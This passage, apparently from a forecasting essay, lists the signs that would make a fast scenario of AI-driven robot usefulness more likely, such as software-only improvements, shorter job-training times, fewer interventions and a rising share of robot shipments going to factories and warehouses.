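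The probability of the fast scenario should rise if robots that customers already own get much better through software updates alone, because that would show that the robots' bodies were not the main limit. It should also rise if the time needed to teach a robot a new job falls from months to days, or if interventions per thousand hours of work halve several times in a year. Faster research alone would be weaker evidence, because an AI system can write many robot-control programs without any of them working for a full shift in a warehouse.

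Evidence from customers will come later but will be harder to fake. If AI is making robots useful, factories and warehouses should take a growing share of shipments even as the total rises, and companies that finish a trial should order more robots at full price. If shipments triple again in 2027 but most of the robots still go to stage shows, laboratories and training centres, the case for the fast scenario will be no stronger than it was in 2026.
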